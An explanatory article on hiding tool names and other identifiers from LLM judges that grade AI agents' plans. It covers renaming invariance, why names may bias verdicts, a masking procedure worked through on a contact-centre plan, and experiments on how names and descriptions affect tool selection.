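# Hiding tool names and other identifiers from LLM judges

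## How an LLM judge works and why names can sway it

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that is used to grade work. The text it grades usually contains many names of software tools, companies, people, variables and other models. Sometimes those names shift the grade even though they are irrelevant to the question the judge was asked. One remedy is masking, which replaces the names with neutral placeholders such as TOOL_A before the judge reads the text.

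### What the judge receives and returns

In the simplest arrangement, the judge relies only on the text in its prompt and what it learned in training. It cannot look anything up or run code. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* by You, Cai and colleagues (2026) gives the formula ŷ = J(x, C), where J is the judge, x is the work under evaluation, C is the context that comes with it (a scoring guide, a model answer, worked examples) and ŷ is the verdict.

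The verdict is usually a score for one piece of work or a preference between two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives short sample prompts for both. In one, the judge writes out its reasoning and then gives a score from 1 to 10 "for helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity". In the other, the judge compares two responses and picks the better one. Prompts like these combine several properties into one grade, which makes it hard to say whether a name was relevant. Any discussion of masking therefore needs a single *criterion*, the one property the judge should assess.

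People use LLM judges when a program can't check an answer exactly, as it can with a sum. Older automatic metrics for translations and summaries, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words an output shares with a reference text, so they do poorly when a good answer can take many forms. Human graders can assess open-ended work, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. In software, *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) describes using judges where tests cover only part of a program's behaviour, and to rank candidate fixes before anyone compiles and runs them. Developers also use verdicts in training, as rewards or to filter training data. A biased judge can then pass its bias on to new models, a risk that Xu, Li and colleagues raise in *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026).

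Many judges now grade agents, which are language models that act by calling tools. Tools are software functions with names like `get_invoice`. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) sets up a typical judge for agents' plans. The judge's prompt contains the user's request, the available tools and their inputs, and the sequence of calls the agent proposes. The judge gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, with a one-sentence justification, on each of four criteria: the choice of tools, the names and shape of their parameters, the order of the calls, and how much of the request the plan covers. Tool names appear throughout the prompt, but the four criteria depend on them to very different degrees.

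### Two plans with the same steps

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a customer the total of their latest invoice, in euros. Two agents propose these plans:

| Step | Input | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the customer's number | `stripe_get_invoice` | `norvet_get_invoice` |
| 2 | the invoice from step 1 | `google_convert_currency` | `pellic_convert_currency` |
| 3 | the euro total from step 2 | `gmail_send_email` | `tavril_send_email` |

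Plans A and B have the same steps, linked by the same inputs. Only the first word of each tool name differs, with well-known brands in plan A and made-up ones in plan B. Each tool name is an *identifier*, a name that points to a particular thing. The *structure* is what stays the same when every identifier changes consistently: the order of the steps, which step depends on which, and, in an argument, the steps of inference.

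If a judge is asked only whether the steps come in a workable order, the plans deserve the same score. If plan A gets 1 and plan B gets 0.5 across repeated runs, the brand is a *surface cue*, a visible feature that changes the verdict even though the criterion does not depend on it.

The error is easy to spot when two plans are identical, but real plans differ in several ways at once. If one agent mostly calls tools from famous vendors, another mostly calls tools that its owner wrote in-house, and the first averages higher on ordering, it may order its steps better, or the judge may favour the vendors' names. The scores alone cannot separate these explanations, because the names vary together with the quality being measured. Statisticians call such a variable a *confound*, and Zhao and colleagues use the same term for presentation cues in code evaluation. Exchanging the two sets of names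 would help identify the cause of the gap, by showing whether the higher scores stay with the first agent's plans or move with the vendors' names.

### Renaming invariance

Logicians and programmers have a precise notion of renaming that changes nothing else. For example, λx. x + 1 and λy. y + 1 both describe the function that adds one. Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, split a vocabulary into interchangeable tokens and tokens with a fixed identity. A consistent renaming is then a one-to-one map that shuffles the interchangeable tokens and leaves the rest alone. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) applies the same idea to variable and function names in Python programs.

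For a plan, a renaming r has to meet two conditions. Every occurrence of a tool name gets the same new name, in the plan and also in the tool list and any reference plan. And two different tools never end up with one name, or a reader could no longer tell which output feeds which step. Let x stand for all the text in which the names occur, and c for the criterion. A judge J of structure should satisfy

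J(r(x), c) = J(x, c).

This property is *renaming invariance*. It should not hold when the criterion is about the named thing itself. If the question is whether the agent used the company's approved payment provider, replacing Stripe with an unknown firm changes the right answer, so the score should change too. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its definitions, where whether an edit should change the verdict depends on the criterion and not on the size of the edit. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) gives the example of formatting, which is irrelevant to whether a summary is faithful to its source but relevant to whether it looks professional.

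Many criteria fall in between. Renaming is harmless only if the remaining text still contains the information the judge needs to apply the criterion. Under one version of the ordering instruction in *AgentJudgeBench*, the judge checks whether analysis steps come before decision or recommendation steps. It has to know which tools analyse and which recommend, and it may have only their names to go on. In the invoice example, replacing `pellic_convert_currency` with TOOL_B leaves the link to step 1 visible in the inputs, but the judge may no longer see why this step has to come before the email.

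Renaming tools consistently does not change the score from a simple rule-based scorer. Verma and colleagues score the order of a plan against a reference plan by counting the positions where the tool names agree and dividing by the length of the reference. If an agent sends the email before it converts the total, only the first of three positions agrees, and the score is 1/3. If each tool has the same new name in both plans, and no two tools share a name, the score is still 1/3 because the same positions agree. This scorer uses names only to tell whether two tools are the same, while a language model gets much more information from them.

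A language model's scores may also vary from run to run, so requiring identical scores is too strict. Xu and colleagues state their condition for an unbiased judge as an equality of expected scores, which for renaming gives E[J(r(x), c)] = E[J(x, c)]. The average should be over repeated gradings of the same plan. Averaging over different plans could make a judge look fair when names raise some scores and lower others. The condition applies only to the score. If the judge writes a justification that mentions the tools, its names should change along with those in the plan.

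A good judge needs more than invariance, because a judge that gives every plan a 1 also satisfies the equation. Chen and colleagues compare such a judge to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They also require the verdict to change when an edit changes the property being judged, and they prove that a judge can meet either requirement to any degree, regardless of how well it meets the other. So the plan that emails before converting must lose points whether its tools have famous names, made-up names or placeholders.

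### Why a name might move a verdict

Zhao and colleagues list visible model names among the cues that earlier studies found to shift scores, so the effect is not in doubt. Its causes are less clear. *BiasScope* (2026) describes existing work as largely limited to confirming known biases under specific conditions. There are three possible explanations, and all of them could be true at once.

The simplest way a name can sway a judge is by association. A language model represents each token, a word or a piece of one, by a list of numbers learned in training. Işık and Li point out that two names therefore enter the model as different inputs even when they play the same role. The word `stripe` appears in a great deal of published code and documentation, while a made-up name appears in hardly any. If the model has learned to link the familiar name with competent work, plan A gets an advantage from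 the name alone. *Play Favorites* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Stureborg and colleagues that judges tend to score text higher when it is more predictable to a language model, and a familiar name will usually be more predictable than an invented one. Xu and colleagues studied how cues such as a "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" label in front of an answer affect the internal states of three judge models. The cues shift a model's internal state in characteristic directions, and artificially shifting the state in the same directions changes the scores of text with no such cue.

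That much is established, but it is conjecture that the shift comes from the words that appeared near a name in the training text. Extending the finding from model labels to tool names requires a further inference. Xu and colleagues also caution that being able to move scores along a direction does not prove that the judge ordinarily reaches its biased scores that way.

A recognised name can call up specific stored facts as well as a good impression. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features inside small language models that respond to whether the model can recall facts about a given player, film, city or song. Those features affect whether the model answers or declines a question about it. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports neurons that act as access points to facts about a single entity, clearly in one model and more weakly in others.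 Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, show that recalled facts can end up in labels, and they call such labels "factually correct but methodologically invalid". They asked models to record only the information in a short text about a person with a famous name. When the text gave no occupation, one of three commercial models sometimes supplied the celebrity's, but all three followed the text when it stated a different one.

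Suppose neither of two plans states the currency of an invoice. If plan A names a well-known service, a judge could fill in the currency from memory of how that service behaves, and mark plan B down as incomplete. Models are known to recall facts from a recognised name, and at least one model tends to use those facts when a text leaves them out. Judges plausibly do the same with tools, though this is an extrapolation. Belief bias, in which a believable conclusion makes a bad argument look valid, is closely related.

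A judge may also rely on a tool's name instead of checking the plan. To check the order of steps, it has to trace every input back to the step that produced it, whereas it can read the name immediately. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions. If reputable tools and sound plans mostly went together in the training data, a rule that favors reputable tools would be right most of the time. Human judges in court may do something similar. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on bail in which judges claimed to weigh many factors, but a rule with only two factors best accounted for most judges' decisions.

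Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, asked whether judges misled by surface features lack the information they need. They used comparisons in which the better-looking answer is the worse one, and trained a small classifier on the judges' internal activity. The classifier picked the human-preferred answer more often than the judges did, so some of the relevant information was present even when the verdict followed surface features. Mukherjee and Sitaram have not shown whether the judges used that information in reaching their verdicts. Judges do follow easy cues such as length and position, which the study covered, but it is still conjecture that they rely on names instead of checking dependencies. Asking a judge will not settle this, because its written reasoning may leave out the cue that swayed it. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tests for such omissions.

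Experiments could tell these explanations apart. Wang and Song compared each famous name with one that shared only the first name, one that shared only the surname, one that differed by a single edit, and an unrelated synthetic name. If only the exact name has an effect, the cause is recognition of a particular person rather than the general impression the name gives. For plans, a tool name such as `strype_get_invoice` could serve as the single-edit comparison. If judges rely on names instead of checking the plan, names should have a larger effect as plans get longer and dependencies get harder to trace.

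Masking removes the name whichever explanation is right, but it does not make the judge better at tracing dependencies. A judge that used names as a shortcut may instead rely on another cue, such as length.

### Blind marking and blind review

People have long hidden names when grading other people's work. In blind marking, an exam script carries a candidate number instead of a name. In double-blind peer review, the journal hides authors' and reviewers' names from each other. Both practices assume that the writer's identity should not affect how the work is judged. Both can fail because a marker may recognize the handwriting, and a reviewer may guess the author from the topic and the citations.

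The comparison is weaker because tool names appear inside the plan and partly explain it, whereas an essay is complete without the candidate's name on its cover. Hiding tool names is more like blacking out the names of the instruments before a reviewer assesses an experiment. A gentler option is to leave the names in and tell the judge to disregard them. Researchers who employ people to label texts write codebooks that tell coders to consider only what the text says, as Wang and Song note, but a codebook works only to the extent that coders follow it.

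LLM judges are easier to study than human markers in one respect. A person who grades the same essay twice will probably remember it, but a model can grade plan A in one session and plan B in another with no memory of the first. Anyone who can run the judge can therefore test directly whether J(r(x), c) = J(x, c).

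## Replacing tool names in an agent's plan, step by step

To rename the tools in a plan, a program has to find every place where their names occur. Besides the tool calls, names can appear in the tool list, the instructions passed to each tool, any reference plan and the judge's scoring rules. A published plan from a contact centre, an office that handles customers' calls and messages, contains examples of nearly all of these.

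### A six-step plan

Nathan, Guha and Kumar (2026), in *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI*, tested how well 14 language models plan answers to business questions about customers' calls. A plan can use three tools:

- T2S, short for text-to-SQL, turns a request in English into a database query and runs it in Snowflake, a commercial data platform. The database includes quality-assurance (QA) scores for the employees who took the calls.
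- RAG, short for retrieval-augmented generation, finds relevant passages in call transcripts and answers from them.
- LLM is a language model that combines, compares and reformats the results of earlier steps.

In one example, the user wants to compare QA scores for professionalism with those for resolution procedures, but only for unresolved calls in which the customer's mood went from negative to positive. The best plan has six steps. The table shortens the instructions, and a number in brackets, such as (1), stands for the output of that step.

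| Step | Original | Masked | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `T2S([], "fetch IDs of unresolved calls")` | `TOOL_B([], "fetch IDs of unresolved calls")` | none |
| 2 | `RAG((1), "find shifts to positive mood within the transcript")` | `TOOL_C((1), "find shifts to positive mood within the call")` | 1 |
| 3 | `LLM("extract IDs from Data Insights in (2)")` | `TOOL_A("extract IDs from the output of (2)")` | 2 |
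| 4 | `T2S((3), "get QA scores for resolution procedures")` | `TOOL_B((3), "get QA scores for resolution procedures")` | 3 |
| 5 | `T2S((3), "get QA scores for professionalism")` | `TOOL_B((3), "get QA scores for professionalism")` | 3 |
| 6 | `LLM("compare (4) and (5), given unresolved status and mood shift")` | `TOOL_A("compare (4) and (5), given unresolved status and mood shift")` | 4, 5 |

The masked column is only an illustration. Nathan and colleagues did not mask their plans, so their judges saw the names T2S, RAG and LLM.

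In their notation, step k is a triple sₖ = (tₖ, pₖ, Dₖ), where tₖ is the tool, pₖ is the instruction and Dₖ is the set of earlier steps that must finish before step k. Masking replaces every tₖ, edits pₖ only where it would identify the tool, and leaves Dₖ unchanged.

### The procedure

1. **List the identifiers.** Start with the tool list, add every name that the plan calls, and then add other names for the same tools. For T2S these include "Text2SQL" and "Snowflake". For RAG they include "Data Insights", the name of a table that only RAG returns.

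2. **Check by program that each tool exists.** The program compares every name in the plan with the tool list, character by character, and records any mismatch. This has to happen while the real names are still there. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, used such a check to filter the data for a test of agents' planning. Their program collects the names of the defined tools, collects the names that appear in calls, and rejects the sample if a called tool has no definition.

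3. **Assign the placeholders.** Each tool gets one placeholder wherever its name occurs, including in the user's question, any worked examples and the scoring rules. The scoring rules are easy to overlook. Nathan and colleagues have a rule against repeated filters that applies only to T2S, and a judge cannot apply it if the plan contains only TOOL_A, TOOL_B and TOOL_C. Drawing the letters at random for each plan is a sensible precaution, because placeholders can bias a judge too.

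4. **Remove mentions from the instructions and outputs.** The program should match whole words. A search for "rag" that ignores capitals would also hit the middle of "average", a common word in questions about scores. Plans in this format can also contain the shorthand `(tool 2)`, which stands for the name of the tool in step 2. If the system fills in that name before masking, the program has to mask it as well. Nathan and colleagues judge plans without running them, so there are no outputs to clean. In a plan that has run, the column headings of RAG's table would identify it.

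5. **Keep the order and the dependencies.** Step numbers, dependency lists and references such as (3) stay as they are. A program can confirm that the masked plan has the same number of steps and the same Dₖ for each. It can also confirm that two steps share a placeholder exactly when they shared a tool.

6. **Send the masked plan to the judge.** The prompt contains one criterion, the masked question and plan, and any tool descriptions or reference plan that the criterion requires. The list that links placeholders to real names stays out of it.

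7. **Map the verdict back.** A score needs no translation. If the judge writes that step 2 gives TOOL_B a job it cannot do, the program restores the name T2S before a developer reads the comment. It helps to ask the judge for step numbers, since it may write "tool B" or "the second tool" instead of the exact placeholder.

### Three strengths of mask

The procedure does not specify how much to tell the judge about each tool. A *name mask* hides the name but keeps the description. The judge would still read that TOOL_B writes and runs database queries, can limit them to a list of calls, and does not track changes within a call. A *type mask* replaces both the name and description with a short label for the tool's function, such as "a database query tool" or "a transcript search tool". A *full mask* removes both and leaves only the placeholder.

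The right choice depends partly on what the names contain. T2S, RAG and LLM are abbreviations for techniques, so they describe a function and carry little reputation. The only brand is Snowflake, which appears in the description of T2S. Masking only the tool names would therefore hide the abbreviation but leave the brand visible.

In the invoice plans from the previous section, by contrast, a name like `stripe_get_invoice` combines a brand with a function, so a type mask can drop `stripe` and keep `get_invoice`. Plans A and B then become the same text, and the currency conversion stays visible.

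Type labels need numbers when two tools do the same job. Sun and colleagues test whether agents recover when a tool breaks. In one of their cases, `FetchAirQualityAPI` fails and `GetAtmosphericPollutionData` is available as a substitute. An agent passes if it switches to the substitute and fails if it retries the broken tool. If both names became "an air-quality tool", the judge could not tell these responses apart. The labels "air-quality tool 1" and "air-quality tool 2" would keep them distinct.

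Stronger masks also hide more faults. Nathan and colleagues publish the earlier versions of the six-step plan, and each version has a different problem:

- The original version gave T2S a single large request that included the change of mood during the call. T2S cannot answer that, because its database does not track changes within a call. Under a name mask the judge can find this limit in the description. Under a type mask it sees a database query tool and may assume that the database has the data. Under a full mask it has no information about the tool at all.
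- The next version gave the change of mood to RAG but had no step to extract the call IDs afterwards. T2S needs a list of IDs and cannot read RAG's table. A judge could work this out from the descriptions, but probably not from the labels "transcript search tool" and "database query tool".
- The version after that had every step except the final comparison. This fault is visible under all three masks, because the instructions alone show that nothing in the plan answers the user's question.

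A reference plan restores some of the information that a full mask removes. If the reference has TOOL_C where the plan under evaluation has TOOL_B, the judge can see that the tools differ, but not whether the difference matters. Good plans often differ from the reference. In a sample that Sun and colleagues annotated by hand, 54 correct answers took a different route from the reference. Their judge, which saw all the names and descriptions, agreed with the human annotators on 92.6% of those answers. Under a full mask, a judge would have much less evidence for telling a valid alternative from an unsuitable tool.

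### What the instructions give away

A judge may recover a hidden identity from the remaining text, which is called *leakage*. In the original plan, step 2 is to find a change of mood "within the transcript". Only RAG reads transcripts, so anyone who knows the three tools could identify TOOL_C as RAG from that phrase. The masked version replaces it with "within the call", which is still a weaker clue because RAG is also the only one of the three that can detect a change during a call.

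A call's arguments can also reveal the tool. T2S and RAG take a list of call IDs followed by an instruction, whereas LLM takes only an instruction, so a judge can recognise steps 3 and 6 as LLM calls from their punctuation. The masking program could make all calls look alike by moving every input into a separate field, but the requests for QA scores in steps 4 and 5 would still point to the database. With only three tools, a clear description of the job is usually enough to identify the tool.

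Making the instructions vaguer would remove details the judge needs. Nathan and colleagues distinguish calls from interactions, a broader category that also covers chats and emails. If the user asks about calls and the plan fetches all interactions, the plan is faulty. A masking program that changed both words to "records" would hide that fault, along with whatever clue it was meant to remove.

Leakage does less harm when the mask is meant to hide a reputation. Even if a judge infers that TOOL_C searches transcripts, that doesn't reveal which company made it. The risk is greater when the remaining text contains a vendor's own terms. In the invoice example, an argument called `payment_intent` would point to Stripe, which uses that term in its API. When the mask is meant to hide the tools' functions, as a full mask is, the contact-centre plan still reveals most of them, however carefully the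 program renames the tools.

### Seven criteria under each mask

Nathan and colleagues score each plan out of 100 on seven criteria, with a separate judge prompt for each. For query adherence, the judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1, which they multiply by 15. For the other six, the judge subtracts the number of faults from the number of steps. Dividing the result by the number of steps gives the fraction of the available points that the plan earns. One unsuitable tool in a six-step plan would reduce the score for tool–prompt alignment from 20 to 5/6 × 20, or about 16.7.

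The table shows which criteria a judge could still assess under each mask. The entries are inferences from the published scoring rules, because nobody has run these judges on masked plans. They apply to the case where the judge has a reference plan with the same placeholders and the program has renamed the tools in the scoring rules.

| Criterion | Points | Name mask | Type mask | Full mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
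| Tool–prompt alignment | 20 | yes | partly | no |
| Format | 20 | yes | yes | yes |
| Step executability | 15 | yes | yes | partly |
| Query adherence | 15 | yes | yes | yes |
| Dependencies | 10 | yes | yes | yes |
| Redundancy | 10 | yes | yes | partly |
| Tool-usage completeness | 10 | yes | yes | yes |

**Query adherence**, which measures whether the plan would answer the user if every step worked perfectly, is the best candidate for masking. Nathan and colleagues tell the judge to ignore which tool a step uses and look only at the instructions and dependencies. A full mask therefore removes only information the judge is supposed to ignore, and it works even if the judge would not have followed that instruction.

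**Dependencies** also remain checkable under a full mask. The judge looks at the list of earlier steps attached to each step and decides whether any entry is missing or unnecessary. In the example, step 6 compares the outputs of steps 4 and 5, so its list should contain both, whether the step's tool is labeled LLM or TOOL_A.

**Format** covers whether the plan is valid JSON, a standard format for structured data, and whether each dependent step refers correctly to earlier output. Tool names don't affect format, but a masking program that reads the plan, renames the tools and writes everything out again could repair an error such as a missing quotation mark. The format check should therefore use the original text, and an ordinary program can do most of it.

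**Tool-usage completeness** requires a plan to use both T2S and RAG when both have relevant evidence. The judge looks in the reference plan for two steps with the same instruction but different tools, and records a fault if the plan under evaluation has only one of them. It therefore only needs to know that the two tools differ. For a question about long calls concerning refunds, for example, the reference plan uses both RAG and T2S to find out what customers are most unhappy about. If the tools are renamed TOOL_C and TOOL_B, the judge can still recognise the two steps as a pair. If the program wrote TOOL for both, or a type mask labelled both "a search tool", the steps would look like duplicated work.

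Judging completeness depends heavily on having a reference plan. Nathan and colleagues had people rank the three best versions of the plan for each of 80 questions, then measured how often the judge put two versions in the same order as people did. Agreement on completeness was 94.12% with a reference plan and 60.13% without one. The judge saw the tool names in both cases, so the names did not make up for the missing reference. Without a reference, a judge that can't see the names would also need the tool descriptions to work out which data each tool can reach.

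**Step executability** means that a tool can carry out each step in one go. A RAG step fails if it contains more than one question. A T2S step fails if it mentions more than three items from lists of database topics, since complex queries can time out. LLM steps are exempt. A judge can apply these rules under a type mask, as long as the rules refer to "the database query tool" and "the transcript search tool". Under a full mask, the judge could still detect an instruction that obviously combines two jobs, but could not determine which test applies. Adding a rule about database topics for TOOL_B would solve that problem by revealing part of the tool's description.

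If the tool names are fully masked, the judge can check only one of the two parts of **redundancy**. A step is redundant if nothing in its output contributes to the final step, which the judge can find by following the dependencies. A T2S step is also redundant if it repeats a condition that an earlier step has already applied, because the repetition can make the database join extra tables. RAG and LLM steps may repeat conditions. In the example, step 6 repeats the unresolved status and the change of mood, which is harmless because it is an LLM step. A judge that could not tell the tools apart might apply the T2S rule to every step and count a fault in step 6, which would lower the score from 10 to about 8.3 even though the plan deserves full marks.

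Masking hurts **tool–prompt alignment** most, because the judge has to decide whether each tool can do what the plan asks. With a name mask, the description still contains the facts the judge needs. With a type mask, the judge could still catch a plan that asks the text-writing tool to look up QA scores, an error that Nathan and colleagues list. It would probably miss a limit specific to one database, such as the lack of data on changes within a call. With a full mask, the judge can only compare the plan with the reference plan.

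Under a full mask, the judge has all it needs for criteria worth 55 points, part of what it needs for another 25, and almost none of it for the remaining 20. A total score from fully masked judges would therefore mix sound verdicts with guesses. The point values might also need adjusting, because Nathan and colleagues set them using scores from judges that saw the names. They chose the values so that the total would rise from the third-best version of a plan to the best.

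### Why a masked judge cannot find invented tools

Language models sometimes plan to use a tool that does not exist. Sun and colleagues sort planning errors into six types, and one of these, hallucination, includes invented tools. When an agent plans one step at a time, their judge must compare each tool name with the list of available tools and treat any difference in spelling, capitalisation or word order as an error.

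After masking, the judge can no longer compare the spelling of tool names. Suppose the tool list contains `RAG` and a plan calls `Rag`. A masking program that ignores capitals would turn both into TOOL_C and hide the error. A stricter program would give `Rag` its own placeholder, TOOL_D, which does not appear in the tool list. The judge could notice that, but it would only be repeating a comparison the program had already made. Type masks are riskier still, because if a plan calls a non-existent tool named `SearchTranscripts`, the label "a transcript search tool" makes it look real.

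This is why the check for existence comes second in the procedure, before any replacement. The errors are too common in some models to ignore. Sun and colleagues had 12 models write complete plans and found hallucinations in 2.7% to 32.8% of them, depending on the model. These figures also include invented facts and results, so the share with invented tools is lower, but the paper does not report it separately.

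Other checks on names are also better left to a program. Sun and colleagues add irrelevant tools to some tool lists and record an error if a plan uses one. A program can find these calls just by comparing names. A masked judge is more useful for what they call logic errors, which include missing prerequisites, circular reasoning and steps in an impossible order. These errors depend on how the steps fit together, which the judge can assess as long as the instructions show what each step does.

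### Masking some criteria and not others

No single mask suits every criterion, so it makes sense to give each criterion its own judge and its own version of the plan. Separate judges help even without masking. When Nathan and colleagues put all seven criteria into one prompt, the judge agreed with the human rankings on query adherence 47.52% of the time. With a separate prompt for each criterion, agreement rose to 85.42%. For tool–prompt alignment, it rose from 52.94% to 81.29%. Both comparisons used a reference plan.

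*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general set of separate judges. The judges assess the whole record of an agent's work, including its actions (GPA stands for Goal-Plan-Action). On records from research agents, the set of judges found 267 of the 281 errors that human annotators had marked, or 95.0%. A single judge found at most 154, or 54.8%. The judges saw the tool names, so these figures show the benefit of dividing up the work, not of masking.

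Jia and colleagues also leave out judges that do not fit a particular agent. Their coding agent relied mostly on one tool and did not write down a plan, so they used only the judges for logical consistency, efficiency and tool calls. The same flexibility would allow a different mask for each judge:

- **Goal fulfilment** is about whether the agent's finished work satisfies the user. The judge needs the results but rarely the names of the tools that produced them, so a full mask is reasonable. The exception is a request that specifies a tool.

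- **Tool selection** is about whether the agent picked the most suitable tool for each part of the task. The judge needs to know what the tools can do, which rules out a full mask. A name mask could be valuable here, because it would make the judge compare documented capabilities instead of reputations. That works only if the descriptions are good. If a tool's description is a single vague line, its name may be the best evidence of what it does, and hiding it would make the verdict worse.

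- **Plan quality** overlaps with tool selection, because Jia and colleagues count the choice of tools as part of a good plan. A judge with that definition needs the descriptions too. A developer could instead narrow the definition to how well the plan divides up the task, and leave the choice of tools to the tool-selection judge. A type mask would then be enough.

- **Logical consistency** is about whether each step follows from what the agent already knew. A type mask often leaves enough information for that. However, the judge also checks whether the agent obeyed its developer's instructions. If those instructions mention a tool by name, the program has to replace the name there as well, or the judge cannot tell whether the agent complied.

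The tool-calling judge checks whether the inputs to each call are valid, so it needs the tool's exact definition, and masking has little benefit. The plan-adherence judge compares what the agent planned with what it did. It can work with bare placeholders if they match between the plan and the actions, and if the instructions and inputs show what each step was for.

A program can also do part of that last comparison. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to match each planned step to the agent's actions. The agent passes if every step the rules can check has a match in the planned order, even with extra actions in between. Such rules may depend on the wording of real actions, so they should run on the original record.

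All the judges should share one set of placeholders, even if only some of them see descriptions, so that TOOL_B means the same tool in every justification. A developer can then compare the comments on step 2 and restore the names in all of them at once.

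## What experiments show about tool names and hidden evidence

The most direct test of whether tool names sway a judge is to have it score the same plans twice, once with the real names and once with placeholders. Searches up to December 2026 found no such experiment, though one may exist under other terms. For now, the case for masking tool names rests on studies of related questions.

The closest experiment to a test of hiding tool names is *BabelJudge* (2026), which tests how well judges compare two records of an agent's work. One record is correct, and the other is a copy with deliberate damage, such as a call to a made-up tool, a nonsense argument or an altered result. A good judge should prefer the correct record. A test of masking would need a similar comparison, because masking is only useful if the judge can still find faults. But *BabelJudge* doesn't hide the real tools' names,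 so it can't show what hiding them would do.

Five other studies each cover part of the question. Two examine how names and descriptions affect a model's choice of tool. The others examine whether tool search depends on tool names, what judges do when evidence is out of view, and how accurate judges are when told to ignore something.

### How names affect the choice of a tool

In *BIASBUSTERS*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied how models choose between tools that do the same job. They took real tools from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for software services, and formed ten groups of five, each for one job, such as forecasting the weather or checking an email address. Each group had 100 requests that any of its tools could satisfy. The model received a request and the five tools, reasoned briefly and called one. Models tend to favour tools near the top of a list, so the researchers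 ran each request five times, with a different tool first each time.

A model with no preference would give each tool a fifth of the calls. Blankenstein and colleagues measured the distance from that even split as

δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/5|,

where Pᵢ is the share of calls that went to tool i. The result is the fraction of calls that would have to move to another tool to make the shares equal. A model that always called the same tool would score 0.8. The seven models scored between 0.28 and 0.37 on average, and most of them favoured the same tools.

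To find the cause, Blankenstein and colleagues changed what the models could read about each tool. In separate runs, they replaced every name with a random 20-character string, shuffled the names within each group, scrambled the descriptions or the parameters, and swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular tools. They compared the choices before and after each change using the same kind of distance.

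Descriptions mattered more than names. For a Gemini model, scrambling the descriptions and parameters together shifted the equivalent of 45% of calls. Scrambling only the most popular tool's description shifted 42%, and the swap shifted 34%. Changing only the names had smaller and less consistent effects. A ChatGPT model showed a similar pattern, with smaller shifts overall.

If judges respond to the same cues, masking tool names could leave much of the bias in place, because the descriptions stay visible. Renaming `stripe_get_invoice` to TOOL_A achieves little if judges can still read praise for Stripe in the description. However, the tools in these groups had names few people would recognise, such as Geokeo and TrueWay, so the experiment gives little information about how much a famous name matters.

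Removing information did not make the choices more even. When the descriptions and parameters were gibberish, the Gemini model's distance from an even split rose from about 0.37 to about 0.42. Scrambling only the names increased it less. A model that can't tell the tools apart by function evidently still favors some of them, and Blankenstein and colleagues could not fully explain why. A judge that sees only placeholders might also choose on some arbitrary basis.

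Another experiment bears on whether models favour names they have met often in training. Blankenstein and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on an extra 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-identification tool, and the tool's share of calls rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. Exposure to text about a tool can therefore make a model prefer it, but the extra text repeated the tool's description and parameters as well as its name, so the name may not have caused the change.

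All of these results are about models choosing tools, not judging plans. A model that must call one of five equally good tools has to break the tie, and a tiny preference can decide every call, but a judge that scores plans one at a time can give several equally good plans full marks. The results are a better guide to judges that must pick the better of two plans.

*Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) tested newer models with deliberately misleading tools. When asked to convert 5 miles to kilometres, for example, GPT-4.1 called `advanced_convert_units`, whose description advertised "research-grade" power, instead of `convert_units`. Across six commercial models, the model called a look-alike with inflated claims at least once in 21.6% of the tasks that included one. Misleading tools of all types received an average of 1.0% of Claude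 Opus 4.8's calls in a task, compared with 17.8% for GPT-5.2 and 31.1% for GPT-4.1.

The name and the description both contained the boast, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But it shows a weakness of the name mask, which would hide "advanced" and leave "research-grade" visible. A type mask would reduce both tools to "a unit conversion tool".

### Renaming every tool in a search index

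An agent with access to thousands of tools needs a search program to shortlist a few. The program typically uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, and picks the tools whose documentation is closest to the request. It can also compare the request with past requests that other agents have shared. *Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index* (Chakraborty, 2026) studied how to use past requests without ranking tools that no agent has used yet too low.

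ZoE gives each tool one score for its documentation and another for its best-matching past request. An unused tool keeps its documentation score. The router reserves some of the five places on the shortlist for tools that match past requests. On a catalogue of 3,180 tools, ZoE shortlisted the right tool for 78.5% of requests that needed an unused one, compared with 68.3% for the router, a difference of 10.14 percentage points before rounding.

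A tool's name might appear in both a past request and a new one, which could have distorted this comparison. Chakraborty therefore gave every tool an opaque name and masked mentions of the old names. There were 3,220 mentions in the documentation, 610 to 723 in the past requests (depending on the random sample) and only six in the test requests. Some names are a single ordinary word or a number, and the program replaced those only where the context marked them as names, so brand names without quotation marks could remain in the text.

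After the renaming, ZoE still led by 10.97 points (95% interval 6.67 to 15.57). Chakraborty does not explain why the lead remained, but there are two likely reasons. The descriptions were still readable, so a request for product records from an online shop could still match a tool that fetches them. The methods also treat unused tools differently regardless of their names. On this catalogue, the router reserved one of the five places for a tool with past usage, which left at most four for unused tools.

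Another of Chakraborty's experiments supports the second reason. When each tool was paired with another tool's past requests, ZoE found the right unused tool more often, by 5.38 points. Its success with unused tools therefore did not depend on past requests that described the right tool, or on the names in those requests.

The renaming test gives the gap between the two methods but not the success rate of either one, so both could have become worse by a similar amount. Likewise, if agent A's plans outscore agent B's by the same margin before and after masking, the mask may still have removed something useful, because the judge might now miss more faults in both agents' plans.

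The search used no language model, so the result can't show whether names influence a judge. It is more useful as evidence that a program can rename thousands of tools consistently, though names that are also ordinary words will be difficult to handle.

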